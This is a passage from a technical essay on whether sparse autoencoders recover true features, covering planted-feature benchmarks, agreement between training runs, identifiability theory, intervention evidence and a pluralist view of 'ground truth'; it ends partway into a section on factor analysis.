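The planted list of SynthSAEBench is much more complicated than these constructed factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation in five steps.

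1. Draw 16,384 weakly correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often it fires. The target frequencies follow a power law from 40 percent down to 0.05 percent.
2. Draw a strength for each active feature from its own Gaussian distribution, with negative values set to zero. The means run from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest.
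3. Switch off every child whose parent is inactive. If several children of the same parent are still active, keep one at random.
4. Multiply each child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average.
5. Add up the directions, weighted by these strengths, and add a constant vector.

The trees have 128 roots, and each parent has four children. This gives 512 features on the second level, 2,048 on the third and 8,192 on the fourth. Step 3 would make features on the lower levels too rare, so the generator raises the children's chances in step 1.

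### Which of its planted features do the data determine?

Inputs where a planted parent fires without a child determine that parent's direction, so their frequency matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report it, but we can estimate it from their settings. If we scale the power law linearly between its two limits and ignore the weak correlations, about 11 percent of root firings come without a child. The same calculation gives 34 active features per input, which matches the published average.

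That 11 percent comes mostly from a few very common roots. The most common root is alone in about 65 percent of its firings, while a root in the middle of the list is alone in about 0.2 percent. The share is below 0.1 percent on the second level and about 3 percent on the third. Because of the compensation for rare children, nearly every parent almost always fires with a child.

If all strengths were fixed, we could therefore add almost any vector to most parents and subtract it from their children, and the decomposition would be almost as good. Varying strengths prevent this in principle, because they spread the activations of each parent and child over part of a plane, as they did for colours and shapes. Deeper levels add dimensions, but the argument is the same. However, the data provide only weak evidence against such changes, because Step 4 ties a child's strength to its parent's. The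 ratio between the two typically varies by only about 10 percent, so the activations stay within about 3 degrees of a single ray.

One variant of the benchmark fits this explanation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary more, decoder MCC rose for every SAE design, but F1 fell because weak firings became hard to tell from overlap with other features.

The children's directions are less certain than the parents'. We can replace a child's direction c with c + 0.5p, rescaled to length 1, where p is the parent's direction, and lower the parent's coefficient to compensate. That coefficient stays positive unless the child is more than twice as strong as its parent, which almost never happens here. The new list reproduces the same activations with the same number of active features and a lower L1, and the child still fires only with its parent. But the cosine between the new child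 direction and the planted one is only 0.89.

The designer can reject this list by requiring the directions to be nearly perpendicular, because the new child has a cosine of 0.45 with its parent, more than twice the largest overlap we expect among the planted directions. This rule works on the testbed, but it is much harder to justify for a language model, where the directions for "dog" and "golden retriever" may well overlap.

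### Results by SAE design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each, at average L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best decoder MCC and F1 overall, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally well. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor recovery scores.

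The Matryoshka result needs some caution, partly because planted trees reward a method that keeps broad features active. The sizes of this SAE's nested reconstructions may also have helped. They use the first 128 latents, then 512, 2,048 and all 4,096, and the benchmark has exactly 128 roots, which are also its 128 most common features. A variant with deeper trees also favoured Matryoshka SAEs, but it had 128 roots too, so it doesn't show whether the match mattered.

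To study matching pursuit, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more. The other designs then explained less variance, but matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their decoder MCC and F1 fell. The researchers call this overfitting to superposition noise. When the planted directions overlap more, a flexible encoder has more chances to approximate an activation with a few latents unrelated to the features planted in it.

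### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a simpler planted world, with 3,200 independent features assigned random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match. All features were equally common in one version, while in the other the most common could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

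| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When all planted features were equally frequent, the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, which many researchers would accept as fairly good reconstruction. Yet only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. When the frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, and the features they recovered were mainly the most common ones.

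A second correct list can't explain these failures. The planted coefficients are independent and not Gaussian, so by Forré's theorem the directions are unique under the designer's assumptions. TopK's success also shows that an ordinary SAE can find them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that a strict limit on every input leaves training less room for other solutions than a limit on the average. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

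The paper also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka had the lowest MMCS. With a limit of 100 active latents, Matryoshka scored 0.375 and TopK scored 0.825. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first by decoder MCC and F1, though they didn't test plain TopK. The two studies almost certainly used dictionaries of different widths, because with 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, MMCS can't rise far above 0.5, so a score of 0.825 requires a wider dictionary. The studies also used different scores and training settings, so their rankings don't contradict each other, but neither is a general ranking of the designs.

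### Planted scores as a judge of other benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, uses recovery scores to audit SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs trained on language models. It recreates three of the suite's tests on SynthSAEBench.

- *Sparse probing* picks the few latents most informative about a label and trains a classifier on them.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers still work.
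- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and checks whether removing the latents for the irrelevant attribute reduces the bias.

The audit involved training 35 SAEs, from five designs at seven levels of L0, and computing the rank correlation between each test and the two recovery scores. The table covers tasks about features that the SAEs were wide enough to represent.

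| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with decoder MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The audit counts a test as valid if it agrees with either recovery score. This criterion is lenient because the two scores often disagree. As L0 rose, F1 fell for four of the five designs, while decoder MCC rose slightly or stayed level. A test that favours denser SAEs can therefore pass by agreeing with decoder MCC, even if it disagrees with F1.

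The audit also included a "perfect" SAE built from the 4,096 most common planted directions and their exact coefficients. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR, even at the usual setting of ten removed latents, possibly because a perfect SAE keeps a planted feature in a single latent, so removing ten also removes several unrelated to the bias. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when SCR removes hundreds of latents.

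A low rank for the planted dictionary is weak evidence against a test if the planted list is only one of several correct answers. But there is also evidence against SCR and TPP from Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. Both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. If the scores were accurate, that would mean SAEs get worse as they learn.

The audit's support for sparse probing depends much more on the planted list. The synthetic probing tasks involve predicting whether a planted feature, or a logical combination of planted features, is active. The recovery scores measure how well the SAE matches those same features. An SAE with an equally correct but different list could do worse on both, and the correlation would still look like evidence that the test works. Sparse probing also doesn't use the decoder. When the audit shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma,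 probing accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857.

### Is a linear planted world a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that no SAE design they tested recovers the planted features perfectly, even when the features are linear by construction. They therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, whereas defenders of SAEs often attribute poor results on language models to the possibility that the models' features may not be linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that a good method should recover clean features even if its dictionary has fewer entries than there are planted features.

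This is a strong argument for the data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the assumptions determine the directions and one design found nearly all of them. On SynthSAEBench, it is strong for features outside the trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear classifiers on the activations, and these detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, well above the best SAE. The activations clearly contain the information, but the classifiers were trained on labels for the planted features, while an SAE has to find the features from the activations alone.

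For the trees, the argument also requires assuming that the planted parents and children are the right way to divide the activations. An SAE that tilted every child towards its parent, as in the c + 0.5p example, would score less than perfectly even though it described the same activations with the same number of features.

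## Does agreement between training runs show that the answer is unique?

Recovery scores require a list of planted features, which a language model doesn't have. Researchers can instead train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights, or *seeds*, and check whether the runs produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several language models, keeping the training data and its order fixed.

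Paulo and Belrose pair the latents of two runs one to one, as decoder MCC pairs latents with planted features. They do this twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of them, and two with 131,072 each for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35 percent of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active, and rose with longer training.

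*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosines over all pairs instead of counting those above a threshold. Its measure, *pairwise MCC*, is decoder MCC with a second run in place of the planted list. It reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. This does not necessarily show better agreement than the 42 percent figure, because an average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with many pairs below 0.7. Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

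Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears in other runs. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the first group was far smaller, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Agreement between runs therefore detects structure that the network learned in training, but it doesn't show whether that structure has only one correct description.

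The studies disagree about which SAE design is most repeatable. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and its batch version, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, an SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no latents that rarely reappeared across training runs, but it explained only 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK at similar sparsity. Rare latents may explain part of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many of them, which lowered the average agreement.

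### How closely does agreement follow recovery?

On a testbed, we can measure both how well runs agree with each other and how well they recover the planted directions. Song and colleagues planted 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. TopK SAEs reached a mean cosine of 0.97 with the planted directions, and agreement between runs rose to about the same level. For standard SAEs, both numbers ended near 0.63, which is poor because two unrelated random dictionaries would score roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in so few dimensions.

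*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 16 larger testbeds. Agreement between runs correlated with recovery at 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the coefficients.

A short calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose two runs each learn a direction whose cosine with the planted direction d is r:

$$w = r\,d + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e, \qquad w' = r\,d + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e'$$

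The errors e and e′ have length 1 and are perpendicular to d. The agreement between the runs is then

$$w \cdot w' = r^2 + (1-r^2)\; e \cdot e'$$

In a high-dimensional space, independent errors are almost perpendicular, so agreement is close to r². If both runs make the same error, e · e′ is 1 and the runs agree perfectly, however small r is.

The ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues fit the first case. On the testbed with 100 planted directions, their recovery was 0.814 and their agreement was 0.664, almost exactly 0.814 squared. The standard TopK SAEs had a recovery of 0.479, so independent errors would give an agreement of about 0.23, but the measured agreement was 0.572. The formula applies only roughly because these figures are averages over latents of very different quality. Still, we wouldn't expect runs with independent errors to resemble each other more than they resemble the planted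 list, so the standard SAEs probably share some of their mistakes.

Spare latents can also make agreement lower than recovery. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, Song and colleagues measured a recovery of 0.95 but an agreement of 0.77. They suggest that several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and that different runs settle on different ones. The scores also cover different latents, since recovery uses only the best 80 pairs and agreement uses all 160.

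In all 16 of Choi and colleagues' testbeds, the features were independent and non-Gaussian, so by Forré's theorem only one list of directions was correct. Successful runs had to agree because they all found that list. The high correlations therefore provide little evidence about planted trees or Gaussian features, for which several lists can be correct.

### Perfect agreement on one of many answers

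*Clustering Stability* (2010) gives a general rule for an ideal algorithm that always minimises its objective. With enough data, the algorithm is stable if the objective has one global minimum and unstable if it has several, for instance because of a symmetry. Agreement between training runs is therefore evidence about the objective's minima, and the objective may have a single global minimum even when several decompositions fit the data equally well.

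Suppose we plant two features along (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), with independent Gaussian coefficients of variance 1. Infinitely many other lists of features with independent Gaussian coefficients generate the same data. We then train a linear autoencoder to reconstruct the data from its first latent alone and also from both latents. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, if the directions are perpendicular, this objective always selects the principal components in order of variance. In this example, the principal components lie at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees from the first planted direction. Every run returns them, so agreement between runs is 1, but the decoder MCC against the planted features is 0.65.

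The absorbed dictionary is another example. On our testbed with dogs and golden retrievers, an SAE that perfectly minimises reconstruction error plus a weak L1 penalty returns "any other dog" and "golden retriever" every time. Pairwise MCC between runs is 1, but decoder MCC against the planted list is 0.85. In the formula, the second latent has r = 0.71, and its error is the "dog" direction in every run. A Matryoshka SAE that perfectly minimised its own loss would be just as repeatable, but its list would be close to the planted one, so both methods would pass the seed test and give different answers.

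Delisle and Tan (2026) report a similar effect in real models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Many language models have a few extremely large activation values, which in GPT-2 put 97 percent of the variance along a single direction v. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the component along v with one latent that points along v, or with two latents at 45 degrees to v, on opposite sides. Each of the two has a strength of 0.707 for every unit along v, and their components perpendicular to v cancel. This works in any plane that contains v, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and different runs find different ones. Of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage to GPT-2's predictions, an average of 47 had no match in another run.

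An L1 penalty breaks this tie, because the penalty is 1.41 for the pair of latents and 1 for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, the share of the top 50 that matched rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The mean number of active latents fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, and the reconstruction error outside v hardly changed. The activations were the same, so the extra agreement came from the new objective. The mechanism must be more complicated than the example with two latents, though, because the number of latents partly aligned with v rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. Most of these latents now had a match.

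Shared starting weights can also produce agreement. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on different text collections but from the same seed, and the pairs agreed at about 0.8, well above pairs with different seeds. They suspect that many later latents had barely moved from their starting positions. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed, so matches between its layers may partly reflect the shared seed. When Delisle and Tan started every run in one experiment with one latent along v, the share of matched latents in the top 50 rose from 5.5 to 68 percent, but the reconstruction outside v got worse.

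### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give separate names to the two properties that these examples pull apart. Let f and f′ be the representations from any two parameter settings that minimise a model's expected loss, and let H be a class of allowed changes, such as reorderings and sign flips. The model is *statistically identifiable* up to H, within an error ε, if there is always an h in H with

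$$\| f - h \circ f' \| \le \varepsilon$$

It is *structurally identifiable* if every minimiser also matches the true factors u behind the data:

$$\| h \circ f - u \| \le \varepsilon$$

Structural identifiability implies the statistical kind, because two representations that both match u must match each other. For reorderings and sign flips, the error at most doubles. The reverse requires assumptions about how the data were generated. Nelson and colleagues prove structural identifiability for an autoencoder followed by ICA by assuming that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process turning them into data distorts distances only a little. Their proof also requires perfect reconstruction. Comparing runs can't show whether the assumptions about the true factors hold.

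The ideal L1 SAE in our example is statistically identifiable. It is also structurally identifiable if the designer planted the absorbed list, but not if the designer planted "dog" and "golden retriever", even though the activations are identical in both cases.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of H. Nelson and colleagues compared two Pythia-160M models that differed only in their training run. After the best one-to-one matching of coordinates, the average difference between the models' representations was 0.22 relative to their spread. Allowing a rotation lowered it to 0.15, and allowing any linear map lowered it to 0.13. Representations from different runs can therefore differ in single directions while matching better as whole spaces.

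*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls agreement a bare minimum, arguing that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they can't both be right. This is reasonable if each SAE is meant to reveal the one mechanism a network uses. But two different lists of features can both describe the activations correctly.

### When poor training causes the disagreement

Nelson and colleagues' definitions compare perfectly trained models. Real training often stops before reaching the minimum, so two runs can disagree even if the minimum is unique.

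In a test by Choi and colleagues with 12,288 equally common planted features in 768 dimensions, TopK SAEs reached a mean cosine of only 0.18 with the planted directions and explained 40 percent of the variance. Their own method, *ConSDL*, has no trained encoder and searches for good coefficients separately for each input. It recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 testbeds, so the features could be recovered from the data and the TopK SAEs had failed to find them. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's agreement was 17.6 percent higher for directions and 35.9 percent higher for coefficients than the average of six SAE designs. The reason for this improvement is less clear, because ConSDL also penalises large coefficients and similar directions that are active together, and these penalties could raise agreement by themselves.

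Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and the higher overlap after longer training supports this. But more training doesn't seem to remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never returned levelled off near 8 percent. Comparing the runs' losses can help identify the cause. A run with a clearly higher loss than another hasn't reached the minimum. If several well-trained runs have the same low loss but different dictionaries, a tie or near-tie becomes more likely.

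Gerasimov and colleagues think many latents are unstable because different runs recover the same subspace but represent it with different directions. To test this, they planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them ordinary and 20 all lying in one plane. Eight features were active at a time, each with strength 1. The latents for ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time.

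This doesn't show that the data leave the 20 directions undetermined. Exactly one feature from the plane is active in about a third of the inputs, and the researchers partly recovered the planted directions by clustering inputs with one active unstable latent. The low rate may not be due to the SAEs choosing different directions inside the plane either. At the researchers' usual threshold of 0.7, two latents match if they are within 45 degrees of each other. Latents spread around the plane would almost always have a match, so these SAEs probably covered the plane poorly or mixed in directions from outside it.

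### Gains from designs meant to be stable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. The first allows negative coefficients, the second adds a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and the third replaces the encoder with the five-step version. The near-complete agreement between runs on planted features did not carry over to Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time:

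| SAE design | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine between runs | Active latents in common, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | about 23 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.87 | about 31 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | about 28 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | about 22 |

Allowing negative coefficients gave the largest gain but also slightly raised the error. The overlap penalty then reduced agreement on Pythia, though it raised the number of shared active latents a little on a vision model.

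Ordered SAEs also had mixed results on Gemma-2-2B. They agreed more between runs than a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen group sizes over the first 1,024 latents, but less over the first 2,048 and over the full dictionary of 4,096.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the five-step encoder's low agreement on Pythia mainly to poor optimisation, and says the SAEs may also be too small for real activations. A third possibility is that Pythia's activations have several good sparse descriptions, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. The paper's planted activations had independent features and probably only one such description, so the encoder's success on them can't show which explanation is right for Pythia.

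## Can the network's later computation, or an intervention, decide between equivalent bases?

So far the evidence has come mostly from the activations. But what a network later computes from its activations can rule out a list of features that fits them perfectly.

### One plane, two networks

We can return to the Gaussian plane, where the planted axes d₁ and d₂ fit the activations no better than any turned pair, such as e₁ and e₂ at 45 degrees. Now suppose the network's next layer is one of these:

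- *Two ReLU units.* One reads c₁ and the other reads c₂.
- *One squared-length unit.* It outputs c₁² + c₂².

At the activation (1, 2), the ReLU units output 1 and 2. Adding 0.5 along d₁ changes the outputs to 1.5 and 2, while adding 0.5 along e₁ changes them to 1.35 and 2.35. Only moves along d₁ or d₂ change one output without changing the other, so the experiment identifies the planted axes. It also determines their signs, which ICA does not, because a ReLU unit passes on only positive values. The experiment requires inputs on which both units are active. At (1, −2), the second unit is off, and a small move in any direction leaves it off.

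With the squared-length unit, no intervention can decide between the planted list and the turned list, because every experiment on one has a counterpart on the other that gives the same result. Suppose one experimenter uses the turned list, finds an activation with coefficients 2.12 and 0.71, and raises the first by 0.5. The output rises from 5 to 7.37. A second experimenter can find an activation whose *planted* coefficients are 2.12 and 0.71, make the same change and get the same output. Both kinds of activation are equally common.

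In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) give a general rule for which linear changes before a layer's nonlinear function are equivalent to some linear change after it. For ReLU, only reorderings and positive rescalings have such an equivalent. If the layer has no nonlinear function, every invertible change has one, so a linear layer does not single out any axes unless its outputs already have their own meaning.

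They also tested the rule on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered much better after a reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

The axes that a later layer picks out may differ from the planted ones. If the two ReLU units read along e₁ and e₂, the same experiment picks out the turned list, whatever the designer planted. If the units read along directions that aren't perpendicular, the direction that changes only the first output is perpendicular to the second unit's reading direction and differs from the first unit's own. A designer therefore has to specify whether the list contains the directions that units read or the directions that change only one output.

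Researchers often replace a network's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measure whether the network's behaviour changes. This test can't decide between exact alternatives, because they all give the later layers the same activation and so all pass. Shi and colleagues therefore separate three claims that need different evidence: that a method has identified the directions, that its reconstruction preserves behaviour, and that changing one feature has the expected effect.

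### Testbeds with and without a network

A testbed made only of sampled vectors has no later computation to observe or intervene on, so it can't provide this kind of evidence. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example with red and blue squares and circles, and counts colour and shape as the true features because later layers read them separately. If we changed only those layers so that each unit responded to one combination, "blue square" would be a feature that the network uses. An SAE trained on the activations would return the same latents in both cases, so in only one case would they match the features the network uses.

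Later layers can also merge two groups of inputs that an intermediate layer separates cleanly, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

A trained or compiled network supplies the missing computation. Compiling a network means writing its weights directly from a description of an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compiled six transformers (the type of network behind language models) that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the transformers sort the numbers and two count them. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each transformer, constrained to keep the same algorithm.

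One method estimates whether two networks share an algorithm by comparing their internal representations. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The comparison allows any linear map between representations, so it can't identify which axes a network uses, but a designer could test for the axes on the same compiled networks.

Another approach, *parameter decomposition*, splits the network's weights instead of its activations. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements:

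1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. Removing any combination of the components that are inactive on an input leaves the output unchanged.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.
4. As few components as possible are active on each input.

We can apply these to the ReLU units above, whose weight matrix is the identity. It splits into two equally simple components along the planted axes or along the turned ones:

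$$I = d_1 d_1^\top + d_2 d_2^\top = e_1 e_1^\top + e_2 e_2^\top$$

Each planted component matters only when its unit is on, which is half the time, so on average one component matters per input. On the turned list, both components matter unless c₁ and c₂ are both negative, in which case the component along e₁ is enough. That list averages 1.75 components per input, so the fourth requirement selects the planted axes. With the squared-length unit, both components of either list matter on practically every input, so the requirements don't distinguish between the lists.

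*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested one such method on toy networks with known mechanisms. An earlier method had recovered those mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings, and needed the expected number of active components in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) continues this work. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* warns that researchers would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to reach the largest models, with no ground truth to guide them.

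### Steering several known concepts

Researchers can *steer* a language model, which means changing one latent's value and measuring the effect later in the network, but they can't inspect two labelled outputs as we did in the plane. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering changes only the intended concept. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The SAEs took activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B as input.

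The latents separated the concepts well by the usual correlational measures. Most were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept, although they generally needed about ten latents for each.

For each concept value, such as past tense, Mueller and colleagues then set the latent that correlated best with it to five times that latent's largest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured the change in the log-odds of each concept value. *Selectivity* is the change in the target's log-odds divided by the summed changes for the values of all other concepts.

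Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE design, the model and how strongly concepts were correlated in training. Each sum includes seven to nine other values, so at 0.25 a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts a shift from present to past tense as two side effects. Even so, the good correlational scores had not indicated such broad effects.

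When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). They conclude that latents can act in separate subspaces without being selective. But this additivity is weak evidence about which axes are right, because the effects of any two directions add wherever later layers respond roughly linearly. In our ReLU network with both units active, the effects of small moves along e₁ and e₂ also add exactly.

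Poor selectivity doesn't prove that an SAE found the wrong directions either. The latent may mix concepts, or the network's later layers may link them. Setting a latent to five times its normal maximum also gives those layers an input they never received in training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. For example, when researchers disable part of a network, later parts can partly compensate.

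An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this for *patching*, which copies part of an activation from one input to another. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for blue objects and 0 for red ones, but no later unit depends on it. The second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs, but a later unit would respond to any other value. The component along the diagonal between the two coordinates predicts colour perfectly. Copying that component from a blue object to a red one changes the red object's activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the later unit responds. This makes the diagonal appear to be the direction the network uses for "blue", although the network never uses it on real inputs.

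### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

In the first, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining *circuit* that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each.

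In the second, they began with an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. They tested each group with an *interchange intervention*, which copies the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms on this network, but 159 ways of assigning steps to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

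| Search | Median explanations, hidden layers of 2 neurons | Median explanations, hidden layers of 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

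These totals exaggerate the disagreement if only the algorithm matters, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation, and a circuit with one spare neuron as a separate circuit. The stronger evidence of disagreement is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

More varied interventions can help decide between competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which nodes A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct if we remove only A or only B, so each node alone looks like a complete explanation. These two explanations are the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring smaller circuits. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B doesn't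 predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation containing only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation with both nodes.

If at least one candidate is exact on every question, adding questions can only narrow the set of exact explanations, but more than one may remain. The 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions, including the one that settled this example.

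### Is there one true decomposition?

Apollo Research holds that a model "surely has some ground truth set of features it uses". It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistics, from features of the model, which organise its computation. One criterion it suggests is to choose the decomposition with the simplest causal graph, meaning the fewest connections. For our two ReLU units, the planted list needs two connections and the turned list four.

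For a realist, the ground truth is whatever the network's computation uses. A planted list of sampled vectors accurately records how the designer made the data, but it can't be the ground truth about a network, because no network is involved.

Even a realist may not get a single dictionary from the network's later computation. Suppose the next layer has four ReLU units, which read along d₁, d₂, e₁ and e₂. The network uses all four directions, and describing what the units read with either pair alone takes six connections. But if we combine all four directions, using the values the units read as coefficients, the weighted sum is 2x instead of x. So although we know exactly which directions the network uses, together with these coefficients they aren't a dictionary in the sense of the generating equation.

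Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. Similarly, they argue, feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who expects a single correct list of features. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

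On this pluralist view, what counts as "ground truth" depends on the purpose. A list with "dog" may be right for one task and a list of breeds for another. The comparison with biological levels fits splitting better than rotation, because e₁ and e₂ are neither coarser nor finer than d₁ and d₂. A purpose can still decide between the two pairs, since someone who wants to change one ReLU output without disturbing the other needs the planted pair. Even on this view, some mismatches matter, because a dictionary that loses information about both outputs is worse for predicting either one.

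*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors. These choices objectively determine which explanation is best, and if several tie, the researcher should report the whole equivalence class. In this sense, the ground truth is the whole class, and the planted list of features is one member of it.

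This makes the ground truth depend on the chosen questions, and a researcher could choose questions that favour a particular method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and requires researchers to report their choice. It also argues that realists need the same analysis, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence rules out the alternatives. I find this argument persuasive, and it fits both of our networks. Questions about how the two ReLU outputs respond to interventions reduce the class to the planted pair, up to order and scale. For the squared-length network, every rotation remains no matter how many questions we add. A realist has no reason to object to this, because nothing that network computes depends on the choice of axes.

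## How have other sciences judged recovery when the answer is not unique?

Planted tests are much older than SAEs. Psychologists were analysing measurements with known hidden causes in 1940, and researchers in causal discovery and cancer genetics have since built their own planted tests. In all three fields, the data can fit several answers, but researchers score such cases differently in each field.

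### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden *factors*. If pupils who do well on one verbal test tend to do well on others, a psychologist might explain this by a factor for verbal ability. The model is

$$x = \Lambda f + u$$

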